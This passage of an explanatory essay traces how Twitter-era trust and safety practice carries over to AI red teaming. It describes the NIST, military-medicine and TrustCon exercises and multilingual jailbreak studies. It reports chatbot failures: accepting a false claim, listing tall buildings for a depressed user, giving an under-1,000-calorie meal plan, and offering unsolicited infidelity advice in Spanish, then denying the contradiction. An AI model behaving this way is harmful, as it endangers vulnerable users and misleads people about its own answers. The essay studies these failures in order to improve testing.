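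This is the stronger of the two examples because Anthropic gave safety as its reason and then built a lasting system around it. Skeadas doesn't make the comparison, but Twitter's Moderation Research Consortium also gave vetted outsiders access that the company considered too risky to give everyone.

### How a model's answers differ from users' posts

A platform company judges posts that people write and others can see, while a language model writes its own answers, usually for one person. In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team explores the effects of this difference.

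Platforms apply different standards to hosting a post, ranking it, recommending it and selling advertising to promote it. They are strictest when the company pushes content to people. A platform can therefore leave up an unpleasant post without helping it spread. A chatbot company doesn't have this option, because its model produces the whole answer.

Platforms can also detect abuse from how posts spread. The former Meta worker recalls that a misinformation detector might barely analyze a post's content, and instead check for the speed and pattern of sharing typical of a coordinated campaign. Private chats with an AI produce no sharing data, so AI companies depend much more on judging the content itself, though they can still look for suspicious patterns across accounts.

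Reporting is harder for the same reason. The journalists and human rights defenders in Twitter's trusted partners programme could report abuse because they could see it. Often only the person who asked for a harmful chatbot answer sees it, and that person may be pleased with it. Others can report it only if the user publishes it, and then it is an ordinary moderation problem for whichever platform hosts it. Outside researchers can't collect private chats as they once collected tweets, so they have to rely on data from the company or test the model themselves.

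The former Meta worker thinks companies should ask what a good answer would be, and that whether a post should stay up or come down was always the wrong question. They could check requests, train the model and check its answers, but should put most of their effort into training. On this view, deny lists are the least useful of Skeadas's practices because they repeat the old yes-or-no decision. Her proposal to train models on related meanings partly answers the objection.

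Forum AI has an interest in this conclusion because its work evaluating models against expert standards belongs mainly to the training stage. The essay also underrates one advantage of written rules. Users can read a rule and argue that a company has misapplied it, but they can't inspect what a model has learned from training.

Legal responsibility may also differ between AI companies and platforms. After a 14-year-old user of Character.AI's chatbots died by suicide, his mother sued the company. According to the Forum AI essay, a federal judge rejected the argument that the US Constitution's free speech protections covered the model's responses. The case settled in early 2026, leaving the wider question open. If courts treat a model's answers as the company's product, AI companies will have a stronger reason to prevent harm than platforms had with posts written by their users.

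The analogy is strongest for the people who do the work. Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, point out that AI testers look for nearly the same things as content moderators, including hate speech, child abuse and graphic violence. Platforms first relied on their own employees' instincts and so underestimated harms to women and minorities. Some moderators later developed post-traumatic stress disorder. AI companies have also begun to use outside contractors. Testers face a further strain because they may have to imagine themselves as harassers or traffickers to provoke harmful responses from the model.

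Gillespie and colleagues offer observations rather than a new study, and they say there is little research on testers' mental health. But the risk is plausible enough to act on now. Skeadas makes a similar point, telling the Gender Security Project that data labellers who look at deepfakes every day need support to avoid burning out.

### Self-governance at AI companies

If AI companies inherited Twitter's safety practices, they may also have inherited the main weakness of those practices, which was that the company could cancel them. Skeadas told the Gender Security Project that trust and safety staff have limited ability to push for change and less standing than the engineers who drive a platform. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) reported rolling layoffs in the field at Meta, Google and Microsoft. Skeadas sees the same trend in responsible AI teams. She told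 Inclusion Geeks that Google had moved away from its earlier AI principles at the start of 2025.

Two events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 give conflicting evidence about its approach to safety. In September the company shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters covered the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports covered the resignation in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, along with OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

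Skeadas spoke before either event, so the comparison with Twitter isn't hers. Twitter's Council could only advise, whereas OpenAI shelved a major product because of its safety tests, at a time of intense competition. Robinson chose to leave, unlike the staff Twitter laid off. But he knew the safety work from the inside, and his criticism suggests that one good decision may not reflect how the company usually works. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results, so a change of leadership or financial pressure could still undo the system, as happened at Twitter.

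Binding law would make safety work harder to cancel but might not improve it. Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?* discusses an argument by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, who worry that companies will "replace action with paperwork" as they comply with laws such as the Digital Services Act. A company could then keep its safety team and file every report on time while doing less to protect people.

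## How does Skeadas use red teaming to bring outsiders into AI testing?

At Humane Intelligence, Skeadas organises exercises in which doctors, trust and safety workers and members of the public look for failures in AI models. When Inclusion Geeks asked who should do this work, she answered, "We should all be red teaming."

An exercise starts with a partner organisation, such as a government agency, whose priorities determine which models to test and for what. Skeadas says the most common subjects are factual accuracy, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The organisers write scenarios to elicit particular failures and recruit people to work through them. Participants talk to the model and flag each answer they think breaks the rules. Annotators then check the flags, because a participant may have mistaken a correct answer for a false one. The confirmed failures show the organisers where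 the model is weak and where it needs new guardrails. An exercise can last a day or several months, and can be held online or in person.

The wording of red-teaming instructions affects the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. An AI attacker used these for 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples, and less often when they defined the harm. Human testers may react differently, but two exercises with different instructions can't be compared by counting failures.

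### Choosing the testers

Skeadas distinguishes expert red teaming from public red teaming. A small group of experts can judge whether a specialised answer is accurate, which she says she couldn't do for medicine, but expert exercises usually cover a narrow subject. Public exercises cover a wider range of harms and also teach participants how AI evaluation works.

Doctors and engineers also need each other to test medical AI. According to *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, many health workers know that language models make mistakes but not how many or what kinds. Technical experts have better methods for finding bias but struggle to define an appropriate medical answer.

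The case for involving the public in red teaming rests partly on criticism of companies testing their own products. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which Skeadas co-wrote, cites the criticism that in-house testers are too alike and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would choose.

Skeadas also separates adversarial testing, where people try to make the model fail, from testing that imitates normal use. She expects adversarial testing to find more failures and normal-use testing to find more realistic ones. For a school chatbot, she would want to know what happens when students use it normally. *Reality Check* (2025), another paper she co-wrote, calls a similar method "field testing" and treats it as separate from red teaming.

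AI can now run many more attacks than volunteers can. To address this, Skeadas helped organise a 2026 workshop on how to expand red teaming while keeping human expertise and the testers' well-being central (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, 2026).

### The public test with NIST

In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an online exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join. Skeadas remembers about 500 participants. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled, while *Red Teaming 2*, a participant's account from Williams College, gives a figure of over 500. The organisers' figure of 457 is the best of the three, but it may include people who never tested anything.

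Participants competed to break the guardrails of AI applications in three scenarios. They tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner ignore dietary needs and a travel planner invent facts. According to the instructions published by NIST (2025), spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and the meal planner for the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias. The travel planner tested whether a model would confidently state falsehoods, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. An application could also fail by withholding information it was supposed to give.

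This was part of a larger pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Kennedy and colleagues mention only three language models, perhaps because some applications shared a model or because the red teamers tested only some of the applications. NIST also tested applications with scripted prompts and with people using them normally, so the results allow a rough check of Skeadas's claim about adversarial testing. The table gives NIST's example scores for guardrail violations, where 10 is the highest risk.

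| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red teaming produced higher scores than ordinary use for all three applications, as Skeadas would expect. But the meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts, and there were only eight of them, so a few well-chosen questions can apparently reveal as much as a large group of testers. NIST warns against comparing one application with another, and three examples are too few to establish a pattern.

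The pilot also shows that flagged failures are hard to check. Across all three kinds of testing, annotators judged that a guardrail had failed in 185 cases and held in 445, and they couldn't decide in another 111. Failures made up 29% of the clear decisions, and 18% in a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated". Neither figure is a failure rate for red teaming alone, and the gap between them suggests that the result depends a good deal on how annotators apply the rules.

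The 30 highest scorers won places at a second exercise at a cybersecurity conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. They attacked office software from four companies, including a tool that generated video. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for organising such tests.

### The military medicine test

Skeadas's example of expert red teaming is an exercise for the US Defense Department, which announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 volunteer clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system compared three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. The department's announcement, which OrangeSlices AI reprinted as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, reports more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

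A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases related to patients' demographics (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare*, 2025). Participants used fictional cases to protect real patients. The organisers also hid the models' identities from participants so that a company's reputation wouldn't influence their judgement.

The department didn't name the models afterwards either, or say how many conversations produced the 800 findings. Eight hundred failures would be alarming in a thousand conversations, but might not be in a hundred thousand. It's also unclear how many of the findings, which were described as "potential", were confirmed. The exercise shows that clinicians can find many problems, but not how safe any of the models was.

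The department planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of questions for testing future products. That would let it reuse what the clinicians knew without assembling 200 clinicians each time.

### The TrustCon workshop

In summer 2025 Skeadas helped run a workshop at TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety workers. Academics, regulators and campaigners also took part. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes how they tested chatbots acting as a virtual therapist and as a history tutor called "Ask the Historian".

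When a participant told the history tutor that Sigmund Freud was afraid of spiders, the model accepted the claim and repeated it later in the conversation. A student who started with a false belief might therefore become more certain of it.

The therapist's failures were more serious. The models consistently refused openly harmful requests, such as those for detailed instructions for violence or self-harm, but they fulfilled some requests that could be innocent coming from someone else. When a participant playing someone with depression asked for the tallest buildings in New York, the chatbot listed them. Another model provided a requested meal plan of under 1,000 calories, which could support an eating disorder.

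When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had stayed within appropriate limits began giving explicit, unsolicited advice on infidelity. One then denied contradicting itself. Skeadas told Inclusion Geeks that models perform worse in languages with little text online, but she counts Spanish among the well-supported ones, so a shortage of training text is an unlikely explanation. The change could also be due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently at different times. The participants would have needed to repeat the conversation many times in both languages to rule out chance.

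Weedon and colleagues draw four lessons:

1. The same answer can help one user and endanger another, so testers need to consider the context.
2. Safety measures that work in English may fail in other languages.
3. Subtle harms need subtle methods of detection. A model that refuses to explain bomb-making may still give dating advice that helps a stalker.
4. Testers should connect their findings to an organisation's priorities and legal duties, but some serious harms won't match anything that the company considers a risk.

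The first three lessons are reasonable conclusions from a few striking examples. The article doesn't name the models or report how often they failed, so readers can't tell how common the problems were. The fourth lesson comes closest to Skeadas's experience at Twitter, where the company decided which outside concerns deserved attention.

### Nuance in newer models

Tests from 2026 support the claim that models often miss nuance. Weedon and colleagues go further than this evidence when they write that AI tools "simply cannot grasp nuance".

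The best commercial models seem to handle requests in other languages more safely than the workshop would suggest. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,235 tasks in English and Korean on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and crime. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally produced less harmful material in Korean than in English. When the researchers removed the tricks that disguised the requests, this difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. The researchers suggest that recent frontier models may treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. They tested only one pair of languages, so the same models could behave differently in Spanish.

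Smaller and older models do worse. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was about equally safe in both. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked in small open models for the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English. For most combinations of model and language, harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of that signal. This does not measure the models' final answers.

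None of these results directly tests the Spanish failure. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that multilingual benchmarks usually treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying. A model could pass such a test and still give unwanted advice about an affair, because that is bad advice on a lawful subject.

The evidence on users in distress is more worrying. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compares general-purpose models with Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot. On prompts about eating disorders, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 gave harmful responses 35% to 40% of the time. With added context, the rates rose to 80% for DeepSeek, 54% for Gemini and 91% for Kimi. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the three models' initial rates were 8% to 13%, but Kimi's rose to 58% with added context.

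This supports the workshop's first lesson, since models that seem fairly safe on isolated questions can become much less safe once context is added. But the large difference between Gemini and Kimi suggests that "cannot" is too strong, because if one model handles the same prompts much better than another, developers can probably improve the weaker one. All three models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may have lower rates.

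### Acting on the results

Even a well-run exercise may change nothing. In an earlier paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and other colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming is for or what decisions should follow from it. They accept that the method can be useful, but warn that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". For example, a company could advertise that hundreds of people had tested its model but not disclose what they found or what it fixed.

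Weedon and colleagues share this worry and ask whether organisations use the tests to understand and reduce risk, or "just to check a box and meet outside expectations". Their article doesn't propose any duty to publish findings or repair failures.

The Arlington exercise shows what can happen without one. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that participants found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that the study never came out, reportedly for political reasons. The four companies may have received the findings privately and fixed the problems, but the public can't check. Kennedy and colleagues had hoped that working with public bodies would make red teaming serve the public better, but a government partner can evidently withhold results too.

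Other exercises have had more visible effects, mostly on later testing. NIST published its pilot report in November 2025 and a manual for planning similar evaluations in September 2026. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence also ran an exercise with Singapore's technology regulator on bias in nine Asian languages and cultures. Kennedy and colleagues say it supplied data for new benchmarks and identified problems that Singapore's government is now pursuing. Cases where one of these exercises led a company to change a particular model are much harder to find.

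For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They ask whether red teaming protects the public or treats it as "a resource being used". Companies get free testing, but without published results, volunteers can't tell whether their work protected anyone.

### Red teaming and Twitter's Council

Red teaming and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council both bring outside knowledge into a company, though Skeadas doesn't compare them directly. Twitter chose organisations that already worked on subjects such as child safety and human rights and could draw on years of cases. The NIST exercise was more open, accepting almost any adult in the United States, but a volunteer usually speaks for one person. It also excluded the users abroad whom Skeadas worried about in her March 2023 essay, though the Singapore exercise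 did more for them.

The Council and red teamers also get involved at different stages. Skeadas says Twitter consulted the Council while it was still developing ideas for products and policies. Red teamers need a working system to attack, and a company may have spent heavily on it by the time they start. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, Singh and colleagues conclude that red teaming can do more good while a system is in development than after it is finished.

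For example, council members foresaw that politicians might use Safety Mode, Twitter's automatic blocking tool, to shut out critics. Red teamers could have measured how often the finished tool blocked the wrong people, but if they were working from a scenario about wrongful blocks, they might never have considered how politicians would use it.

*Experimental Publics* separates instrumental from deliberative public feedback. Roughly, people give instrumental feedback when they supply information that improves a system, and deliberative feedback when they debate what it should do. Most red teaming is instrumental, because the organisers and their partner choose the models and scenarios in advance. NIST gave testers a little more say by asking whether they had seen harms outside the assigned scenario. The Council allowed more deliberation, and its members could write to Twitter's leaders when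 they thought the company was ignoring them.

Neither arrangement requires the company to respond. Red teaming has the advantage of producing records of specific failures that engineers can reproduce, and a company can dismiss an adviser's prediction more easily than a transcript of its own model giving dangerous advice. But the Council was permanent, so Twitter had to close it publicly to stop consulting it. A company that doesn't like what red teamers find can choose not to hold another exercise.
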